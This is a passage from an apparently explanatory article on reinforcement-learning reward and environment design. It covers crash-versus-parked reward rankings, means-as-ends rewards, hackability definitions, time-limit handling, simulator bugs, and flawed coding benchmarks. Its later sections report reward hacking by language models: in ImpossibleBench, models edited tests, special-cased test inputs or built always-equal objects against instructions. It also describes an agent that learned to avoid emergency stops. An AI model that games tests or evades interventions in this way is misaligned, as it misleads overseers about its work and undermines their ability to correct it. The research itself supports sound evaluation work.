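| 1 km route in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
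| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Nine of the ten closely examined rewards could be used to compare a crash with a parked car, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven was for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

A successful drive scores highest under all nine rewards, so these failures do not show that crashing is the best policy. The error is in the ranking of less successful outcomes. This matters for a car that cannot yet drive well, and also for a skilled one, because no policy on a real road is certain to succeed. The wolf's reward would fail the same check, since it ranks running straight into a rock above a minute's chase that catches nothing.

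### The crash risk that a reward accepts

The remaining two rewards scored the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk of a crash they would accept. Let $p$ be the probability that a drive succeeds. Driving and staying parked have the same average return when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

In the junction task, the car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and it gains 1 point for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1. So

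$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

The reward favours driving over waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its trips, or about one in six. Since the route is only about 20 metres long, a car at that threshold would crash once every 0.11 km. This calculation leaves out discounting. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 applied at every step, the threshold falls only to about 13%.

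The other reward, for driving among pedestrians, was the strictest of the nine, but it still allowed a crash on 3.8% of trips, or one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. They had to assume route lengths and speeds for many of the tasks, but no plausible change to those assumptions would eliminate so large a difference.

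We can solve the junction calculation for the penalty that a given standard of safety requires. If the designer accepts a crash risk of $q$ per trip, the collision penalty has to be $1.8/q - 0.9$. To require the drunk teenager's standard of about one crash in 100,000 of these short trips, the designer would need a penalty of roughly 180,000 points instead of 10.

A penalty of that size may trap the agent in a local optimum where it never moves, an objection that Knox and colleagues acknowledge. A beginner that crashes on one trip in ten would lose about 18,000 points per trip on average, but only 1 point if it waited instead. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They did not test either remedy, but they are right that the final reward should not depend on how badly the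 agent currently drives.

### Paying for a means as if it were the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that giving an agent even a small reward for useful steps on the way to a goal can make the worst possible policy score best.

Their example has three states, and at each step the agent chooses to move on or stay. In the common state it earns nothing, and moving on succeeds only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Success takes it to the means, where it loses 1 point per step but which it must pass through to reach the goal. Moving on from the means always succeeds. The goal gives a large reward $M$, and then the agent returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step.

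We chose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$ for this example. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. It therefore earns 99 points every 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever earns −1 per step, the lowest average reward any policy can get.

Now suppose the designer gives $M/20$, or 5 points, for each step at the means and leaves the other rewards unchanged. An agent that always moves on then collects 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that stays at the means collects 5 per step. The best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever, although its true reward averages −1 per step.

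The size of $M$ makes no difference in this version, because the reward for the means grows with it. Staying earns more whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1/19. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, a full cycle would take 12 steps on average and earn 8.75 points per step, so the same reward for the means would not make staying the better choice.

The *value* of a state is, roughly, how much reward the agent can expect from there onwards. The value of the means is about $M$ higher than that of the common state, because the goal is one step away. Mixing a 5% share of value into the reward therefore adds about $M/20$ at the means. Marklund and colleagues also prove more generally that, however small the share, the best policy under the mixed reward stays at the means if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

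The theorem covers only these three states, and it doesn't show how often real tasks behave like this. But it suggests that designers look for a goal that the agent cannot reach often and an intermediate state where it can stay indefinitely. A game that gave a wolf a bonus for being near a sheep would meet both conditions if a catch ended the game. If the bonus exceeded the time penalty and there was no time limit or discounting, the wolf would earn the most reward by staying near the sheep and never catching it.

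Marklund and colleagues discuss two practical cases. In the first, from 1998, an agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it. In the second, an agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward that a program had learned from human judgements. The agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

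Their explanation is that people who compare two short clips of play tend to choose the one that ends in a more promising position. The usual method for learning a reward from such choices treats that promise as reward already earned. If people judge in exactly this way and the method has unlimited data from comparisons of single moves, the learned reward equals each state's value plus a constant. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best policy under that reward stays at the means for any $M$ above about 1.01. Real comparisons use longer clips, from which the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

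### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design rewards. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, work on a small task for an hour each.

The task was a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

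A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added shaping. Although the participants were experts and the task was very simple, only 47% of their final rewards were valid when the food and water were as far apart as possible, compared with 83% when they were close together. Booth and colleagues calculated an approximately optimal policy for each reward without training an agent on it, so unlucky or unfinished training cannot explain the failures.

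One participant submitted these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting about 0.3 per step while hungry, even though each reward value looks sensible as a grade for the agent's condition. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty. Once it is both hungry and thirsty, it loses a point per step until it gets back to the water.

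Most participants (83%) graded states in this way, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. One participant noticed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's final reward function still gave 0.5 for that state and was invalid for the most distant layout.

The study also supports the warning about trial and error. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Many of the chosen rewards would therefore transfer poorly to another algorithm. The participants' own agents may still have performed well, because the researchers used their own settings for this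 test.

In a separate experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean identical rankings). This may be partly because the discount factor can change which policy is best. But changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates and cannot affect which policy is best, also gave a correlation of 0.11. An agent's failure under one choice of settings is therefore weak evidence of an error in its reward.

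These results come from one small grid and a group of mostly students. Experienced engineers might do better, though their tasks are usually harder to specify.

### What it means for a reward to be hackable

Researchers call a reward a *proxy* when it stands in for what the designer really wants, the *true reward*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy is open to reward hacking. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

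$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi').$$

In other words, an agent could switch from one policy to another and raise the proxy while making the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, because the omitted kitchen is never worth enough to reverse the proxy's ranking.

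That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both measures, while one that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may include random choices, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return. But for any finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs exist.

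A designer can conclude that leaving something out of a reward is rarely harmless, even if it looks minor. But nearly every proxy is hackable under this definition, so the definition cannot separate good rewards from bad ones. It also does not cover how much worse the result could get, or whether training would ever reach the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. The wolf's reward is hackable if the true reward is the number of sheep caught, because it can rank a poor hunter below a wolf that crashes immediately.

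A later definition is closer to what a designer usually wants to know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. It calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The CoastRunners reward would probably be hackable with human play as the base policy, because human players finish races and the circling boat doesn't. The wolf's reward would not be hackable as long as a good wolf can catch sheep often enough, because the best policy under that reward is then to hunt well.

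*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves that, under the conditions of its theorem, the rewards it repairs are not hackable, meaning that the best policy under the repaired reward does at least as well as the base policy. This guarantee does not cover an agent that has not learned that best policy, like the wolf at the rock.

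## Checking the environment for errors

A reward function can pass every check and still produce odd behaviour, because the behaviour it favours depends on the rest of the task. On the cliff grid, a 10-point penalty for falling deters the agent if a fall sends it back to the start, but if a fall ends the episode, the agent can lose less by falling than by continuing. The designer therefore has to inspect the environment too. A sensible order is to check the end conditions first, then the time limit, the agent's observations, the simulator and the program that computes the score. The first two take minutes to check, while a fault in a simulator can go unnoticed for years.

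### How episodes end

The designer lists every event that ends an episode and asks whether the task is really over at that point. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a documentation page, lists these events for the driving simulator MetaDrive. An episode ends when the car reaches its destination, leaves the road, runs for the maximum number of steps, or hits another vehicle, an obstacle, a person or a building.

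The code is a safer source than a description for the list of conditions that end an episode. MetaDrive's list includes crashes with other vehicles and obstacles, but in the code printed below it, each kind of crash ends the episode only if its setting is switched on. The list also includes the maximum number of steps, but by default the program reports reaching it as a time limit rather than a termination.

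The simulator also has a safety version, in which crashes with vehicles and objects don't end the episode. In the ordinary version, a car that hits another vehicle gets −5 and loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. In the safety version it can keep driving, so a penalty of the same size deters it less.

### The time limit in the learning update

Software packages call a stop at a time limit a *truncation*, and a learning program should usually treat it differently from a termination. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, explains the difference with a racing car. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent should learn to drive the set number of laps as well as possible, but if it is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race would continue.

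The difference enters through the target that the learning method uses to update its estimates. Let $V(s)$ be the estimated value of state $s$. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated at } s' \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, even if a time limit stopped it there.}\end{cases}$$

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a common mistake to use the first line for time limits too. The method then learns that nothing would have happened after the cut-off.

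Suppose a wolf wanders about an empty field, where every second looks the same to it, and loses 0.1 points per second with a discount factor of 0.99 per second. If the game has no natural end, the true value of wandering is −10, as calculated earlier. An ordinary update agrees with this, since −0.1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10. But if the program treats a time limit of $T$ seconds as a termination, one update in every $T$ uses a target of just −0.1. The estimate settles at the average:

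$$V = -0.1 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right) \times 0.99\,V.$$

| Time limit, wrongly treated as a termination | Estimated value of wandering | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −0.9 | −10 |
| 100 seconds | −5.0 | −10 |
| 1,000 seconds | −9.1 | −10 |

With a rock one second away, crashing scores −1.1. Under the 10-second limit, the mistake therefore makes wandering look better than crashing, although crashing is much better for a wolf that cannot hunt. Correcting the mistake could make a wandering wolf run at rocks. The correction would still be right, but a designer who saw only the videos might conclude that it had broken the training. When the steady reward is positive, the mistake instead makes staying in the episode look less valuable than it is.

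However, if the limit is a real rule of the game and not just a convenience for training, the first line of the formula is correct.

Pardo and colleagues demonstrated both cases on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move lost the agent a point, standing still lost nothing, and the episode stopped after three steps. An ordinary agent, which treated the cut-off as a termination and didn't know the remaining time, always headed for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it. A second agent also treated the cut-off as a termination but knew the remaining time. It went for a goal only if it could get there, and otherwise stood still. A third agent treated the cut-off as an interruption and learned to go for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy when there is no time limit.

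They also trained Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, in both ways. When they treated the limit as an interruption, an agent trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When they treated a 300-step limit as part of the task and included the remaining time in the agent's inputs, the robot learned to dive forward just before the end to gain extra distance. The dive is the right behaviour if the goal is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. If the designer wanted a robot that could keep hopping, it would be a symptom of a misspecified environment, even though the reward for moving forward was reasonable.

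Mishandling a time limit can also look like a failure of training. On several of the 19 simulated control tasks that Pardo and colleagues tried, agents without a clock at first kept pace with agents that had one, then levelled off. As an agent improves, it falls less often and reaches the time limit more often, so it starts to get inconsistent returns from situations that look alike. A designer would probably suspect a plateau or a local optimum. In another experiment, a method that learned from stored past experience got worse as the store grew. A designer might have blamed the size of the store, but handling the time limit correctly removed nearly all of the effect.

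Confusing termination with truncation should matter most when episodes are short and a good agent regularly survives until the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues note that agents often do reasonably well without a clock, for example because they rarely reach the limit or because heavy discounting hides the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction "the most consequential implementation detail", which seems too strong as a general claim.

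The rule also applies to other external stops. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervising an agent could press an emergency stop. When the learning program treated the stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid interventions at the expense of the task, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the additional reward in this stage of training was always zero, so the agent didn't need an explicit penalty to learn to avoid interventions. Treating the stop as a truncation fixed the problem because the update still included the value of the next state.

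### What the agent cannot observe

An agent can only adapt its behaviour to things it can observe or work out. If two situations call for different actions but give the agent the same inputs, it has to use the same rule in both, and the best compromise may look absurd.

A small problem from Pardo and colleagues shows this. The agent starts in a state where it can stay for no reward or jump for 1 point. After the jump it is trapped and loses a point at every remaining step. In an episode of ten steps, an agent that jumps at once scores 1 − 9 = −8, one that never jumps scores 0, and one that jumps on the last step scores 1. But an agent without a clock or a memory cannot distinguish the last step from the first, so the best it can do is never jump. To an observer, it seems to be stuck in a local optimum because it never collects the available point. More training would not help, but adding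 the remaining time to its inputs would.

The wolf may have had the same problem. Chasing for ten seconds and then hitting a rock was a good policy for a wolf with modest skill, but to follow it, the wolf has to know how long it has been chasing. Without that information, it can only roughly approximate the policy, for instance by turning towards the rock at random moments. ChinAI's account doesn't specify whether the wolf had this information.

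Hidden obstacles have a similar effect. Suppose a pit opens in one particular square of the cliff grid, in the row beside the cliff, in one episode out of ten. As with the cliff, a fall loses 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. An agent that can see the pit walks straight across the square when it is solid, which takes 13 steps, and goes round it when the pit is open, which takes 15. An agent that can't see the pit or remember earlier falls should go round the square every time. Walking straight would save it two steps in nine episodes, but in the tenth it would fall, return to the start and walk into the pit again. On video, the detour usually looks pointless because the square is solid in most episodes.

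Missing observations can also make repeated runs produce different results. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a car stuck in a queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead before time runs out. At each step it can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up a place, or try to overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a fatal collision. The sensible choice depends on the time left. Agents that could observe the time left learned to choose well, while those that couldn't settled on poor strategies that varied with the seed. Variation between seeds usually suggests that training is getting stuck in local optima, and that may have happened in some of these runs, but without observing the time, no agent could have learned to take more risks as it ran out.

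Before training, the designer can test the observations by trying to choose the right action from the agent's inputs alone. If a person with only those inputs couldn't tell whether to jump or stay, the agent probably can't either, unless it can build up the missing information itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated organisms that had to follow a trail of food but had no sensor for its end. The researchers expected the best ones to go one step too far, for a small penalty, but in one run an organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

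Sometimes the inputs contain too much information. In another case from the same collection, simulated agents had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best agents ignored nearly all their inputs, including how the objects looked. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could do the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward. Once they randomised the order, this strategy stopped working.

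### Faults in the simulator

A simulator calculates what happens after each action, and its errors become part of the world in which the agent learns. Irpan gives a second-hand account of a friend training a simulated robot arm to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, but the table was not fixed to the floor. The arm learned to hit the table so hard that it fell over, which moved the target next to the end of the arm. The reward for reaching the target was sensible, and the fault was in leaving the table loose.

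The collection by Lehman and colleagues is better documented, because the researchers who saw the behaviour contributed the accounts. Most of the cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which copy and randomly vary the best-scoring candidates instead of adjusting a single policy. Both methods favour whatever scores well, so a fault in a simulator can skew the results of either. The collection is a "greatest hits" chosen from 90 submissions, so it can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is either.

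In one case, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to move across the ground in a simulator that calculated motion in small time steps. To save computing, the simulator used larger steps for robots made of fewer cells, on the assumption that they would be more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the time step so large that a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground between calculations, before the simulator detected contact. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the robot upwards, and the energy this added let the robots drift rapidly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the time step was calculated.

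An unexpectedly quick solution can be a sign of such a fault. In 1997, Feldt used evolution to design a controller for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, which the program sometimes recorded as zero. A force of zero put no stress on the aircraft or its pilot, so the solution received a perfect score.

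A fault can also make a task harder and so produce clumsy behaviour. After Moriarty and Miikkulainen modified a robot-arm simulator, evolution took five times as long to find a way of reaching targets, because a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round a little, and repeated this until it reached the target. This was an effective way to turn an arm whose main motor didn't work, although it looks like the product of poor training.

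Commercial software has such faults too. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q*bert and found an unknown bug: after a certain sequence of moves, the first level ended but the next one never began, and the player kept scoring points. The best published score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Such bugs can go unnoticed through decades of use, as this one did.

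Watching the highest-scoring episodes can help the designer find errors, especially those that score more than should be physically possible. For the soft robots, the designer could also replay the same policy with a smaller time step. The robots should still walk after this change unless their way of walking depends on sinking into the floor.

### Tests that score code

When an agent writes or repairs programs, the scorer is often a set of tests that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing programs, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared the output with stored files. One candidate program deleted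 the files, and the scorer then gave every candidate a perfect score.

Those tests accepted bad programs, but tests can also reject good ones. An agent then earns nothing for a correct solution and can score only by guessing what the tests require or by cheating.

SWE-bench Verified tests language models on 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task failed any solution that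 lacked a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tasks are naturally common among those that a good model fails. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because it did not examine the other 362.

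A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project had added that parameter in a particular release.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. An independent audit of the whole set, reported on the forum page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This lower figure seems to leave out tests that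 are too lenient, which OpenAI's engineers found in 9.4% of tasks.

Both benchmarks test finished models and are not training environments. The audits measured how often the scorer is wrong, but they cannot show what a model would learn if it were trained with that scorer.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) broke tests to find out what models do when a correct solution cannot pass. They started with tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. In the "one-off" version of each task, they changed one expected answer to a wrong one. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the model to follow the description, to stop and report any flawed tests, and not to modify them. Any pass therefore meant the model had departed from the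 description or altered the tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls to a function so that it could return two different outputs for the same input. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that tested as equal to any piece of text.

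The wording of the instructions strongly affected the pass rate. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest one, while o3 went from over 85% to 33%. One of the loose prompts told the models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass under that prompt is weak evidence of bad conduct. But the pass rate was also above 85% under a prompt that left out the instruction to pass the tests. Letting the models flag a task for human attention and stop reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. This option in effect changed the environment's end conditions, since the models could now leave an impossible task without cheating.

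*EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, points out that many of these passes involve correcting a wrong test. A human programmer might well do the same, although these models had instructions not to. Making a function return a wrong answer for one test is harder to defend. *EvilGenie* also found some reward hacking on problems that models could solve honestly, which is arguably more worrying.

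Some ImpossibleBench tasks are broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because their altered test files had faults, such as failing to compile. If a test file does not compile, even a dishonest solution fails unless the model repairs the file, so these tasks may have distorted the published rates.

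The models in the main experiment did not learn from these tasks, so the rates describe how models behave after their earlier training. Suppose a designer used such a task for training, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Honest work would score 0 and cheating would score 1, even though the reward rule, "pass the tests", would look reasonable.

### Faults in training sets for coding agents

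Some training sets contain many tasks in which honest work can fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training models to repair software. Two AI models searched 2,265 tasks for reasonable fixes that the tests rejected, and had to run each fix to prove the rejection. They found such fixes for 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Both models' checks supported 963 of these findings, and only one model's checks supported the other 128. The exact share is uncertain because AI models also judged whether each fix was reasonable, which running the code can't prove.

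Tasks can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the tests. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examines artificial websites for training web agents. It found that 12.4% of the tasks an automatic check had marked as feasible were infeasible. The paper's own verification method reduced this to 2.3%.

A designer can check for lenient tests by having a model try to pass them with a wrong solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, another training set. Any cheats the model seems to find also need checking. In one sample, 14 tasks seemed open to cheating, but three of the supposed cheats passed only with the correct fix in place. In the audit's comparison of 134 published sets of results, models' success rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that the attacking model could cheat on than on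 others of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because the attacking model could pass those tasks at all, and the leniency of the tests had only a modest effect.

Training on lenient tests doesn't necessarily make a model worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on short Python problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The amount of reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the model still improved. A model has to find a loophole often enough to learn from it, and a more capable agent with access to files and tools would have more ways to find one than the model had on these short problems.

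*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that some weaknesses in a scorer appear only as the agent improves. Designers who inspect the tests only before training will miss these weaknesses, so they have to keep checking high-scoring solutions as training goes on.

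## How training gets stuck when the reward is right

Suppose the wolf still runs at rocks after a designer has checked the reward and the environment, found no fault, and calculated that catching sheep scores highest. Training has probably settled on a poor policy. This can happen because, as Irpan points out, the data come from the current policy, so the agent learns only from its own behaviour. A wolf that chases less often gets less practice, so it stays bad at chasing, and chasing continues to score badly.

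### How a bad habit forms

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and earns reward for its forward speed. In the failed run that Irpan describes, it learned to travel on its back. He guesses that random movements early in training sometimes made the robot fall forward, which earned more than standing still, and training strengthened this until it fell forward every time. A sudden burst of force then turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more, so training strengthened that too. Once the robot always landed on its back, learning to move in that position was easier than learning to get up and run.

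Each step in this account improves the return, but the robot still ends up far from the best policy. Copies of the policy saved at successive stages of training could show whether his guess is right.

A policy can also behave badly from the start. In Irpan's other failed run, where the arm spun instead of reaching for its target, the network's random initial weights happened to produce nearly maximal forces at the joints. Once the arm was spinning, it needed several exploratory actions in a row to slow down. If it needed five, each with a 10% chance, it would get all five in only one attempt in 100,000.

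A more extreme case occurred in Agence, an interactive film about small creatures on a tiny planet. In one simulation, each agent trained its own network and earned reward only for eating an object that grew from a seed. One agent threw itself off the planet every time. The film's makers noted that agents that don't learn to survive have less experience to train on. An agent that falls after two seconds of a one-minute episode collects a thirtieth of the experience of one that stays on, and probably none of it involves food. Falling earned no reward, so the agent had no incentive to jump, but it also earned nothing by staying on the planet until it had eaten something.

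### A model of the wolf with two parameters

We can follow this loop in a small model of the wolf. The model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to the real game. In each episode, the wolf chases a sheep with probability $a$ and otherwise runs into a rock one second away. A chase always lasts 60 seconds and succeeds with probability $q$. With the wolf's real rewards, the average return is

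$$J = a(10q - 6) + (1-a)(-1.1) = -1.1 + a(10q - 4.9).$$

When $q$ is below 0.49, the break-even catch rate calculated earlier, chasing more often lowers the return. If a wolf with $q$ below 0.49 always crashes, so that $a = 0$, a small increase in $a$ lowers its return, and a small change in $q$ has no effect because the wolf never chases. No small change improves this policy, so it is a local optimum. Its return is −1.1, while a wolf that always chases and always succeeds scores 4.

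Training a neural network changes $a$ and $q$ only indirectly, by adjusting the network's numbers. The model represents these with two parameters, $x$ for the tendency to chase and $y$ for skill, and turns them into probabilities with the logistic function:

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

Suppose training follows the *gradient*, which means that it moves each parameter in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average return. Then

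$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a(1-a)(10q - 4.9), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 10\,a\,q(1-q).$$

The second equation contains the feedback loop. The wolf's skill always improves, but at a rate proportional to $a$, the share of episodes in which it chases. The first equation makes $a$ fall until $q$ reaches 0.49, so the wolf learns to hunt only if $q$ reaches that value before the wolf has almost stopped chasing.

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that

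$$x + e^x - \left(0.02y + 0.51e^{y} + 0.49e^{-y}\right)$$

stays constant throughout training. This lets us calculate how rare chasing becomes. In every row of the table, the wolf starts by chasing in half of its episodes. If each update moves the parameters by a tenth of the gradient, ten updates make one unit of time.

| Catch rate at the start | Lowest share of episodes with a chase | Time until the wolf chases in half of its episodes again |
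|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 17 units |
| 5% | 0.07% | about 1,600 units |
| 1% | about $7 \times 10^{-21}$ | about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ units |

The wolf in the first row catches about five sheep per hundred episodes at the start and three at its worst, then improves until it catches one in nearly every episode. The early decline would worry a designer who counted sheep, but the wolf's return rises the whole time, from −3.05 through −1.1 towards 4. Sdust reported a similar pattern, in which wolves got worse at catching sheep and then succeeded with more training. The resemblance shows that his account is coherent, but it can't show that the real wolf followed this path.

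The wolf in the last row starts with a tenth of the skill and in practice never recovers. Once chasing is rare, $1/q$ falls only about as fast as $2 \ln t$ grows, and it has to fall from 100 to about 2. After a million units of time, the wolf would succeed in only about 1.5% of its chases, and it would chase in about one episode in five million. A computer that made a billion updates a second, each covering one unit of time, would need about 5,000 years for the wolf to recover.

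Strictly speaking, both wolves are on a plateau rather than in a local optimum, because the logistic function never gives a probability of exactly zero and so the gradient always points towards slightly more skill. The true local optimum, at $a = 0$, is infinitely far away along $x$. The length of the plateau matters to a designer because more training gets the first wolf off it but doesn't help the last.

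The model also makes the training method look better than it is by giving it the exact gradient. A real program estimates the gradient from episodes. If each unit of time were one episode, the wolf in the last row would chase only once or twice between its thousandth and its millionth episode, and it would almost certainly catch nothing. The program would then have no evidence that chasing could score well.

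Real training differs from the model in other ways. The same network weights affect both chasing and crashing, so practice at steering into rocks might improve or damage the wolf's hunting. Catch rates would also vary between situations, and a sheep close enough to catch easily could restart the learning.

### What the mathematics guarantees

The model belongs to a family of methods called *softmax policy gradients*. For each situation, or *state*, the program keeps one number $\theta$ per action and converts these numbers into probabilities:

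$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}.$$

With two actions, this is the logistic function. If every state has its own separate numbers, the problem is *tabular*.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that softmax policy gradients converge to the best policy in any tabular problem with a finite number of states, but only in the limit of endless training. The theorem assumes exact gradients, sufficiently small steps, discounting and some chance of starting an episode in each state. The paper leaves open whether the result holds without the condition on starting states.

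Starting states matter in the wolf model because every episode starts before the chase, so the wolf practises hunting only if it chooses to chase. If a tenth of the episodes began mid-chase, the wolf's skill would improve however rarely it chose to chase, and even the wolf with a 1% catch rate would pass 49% within about 110 units of time.

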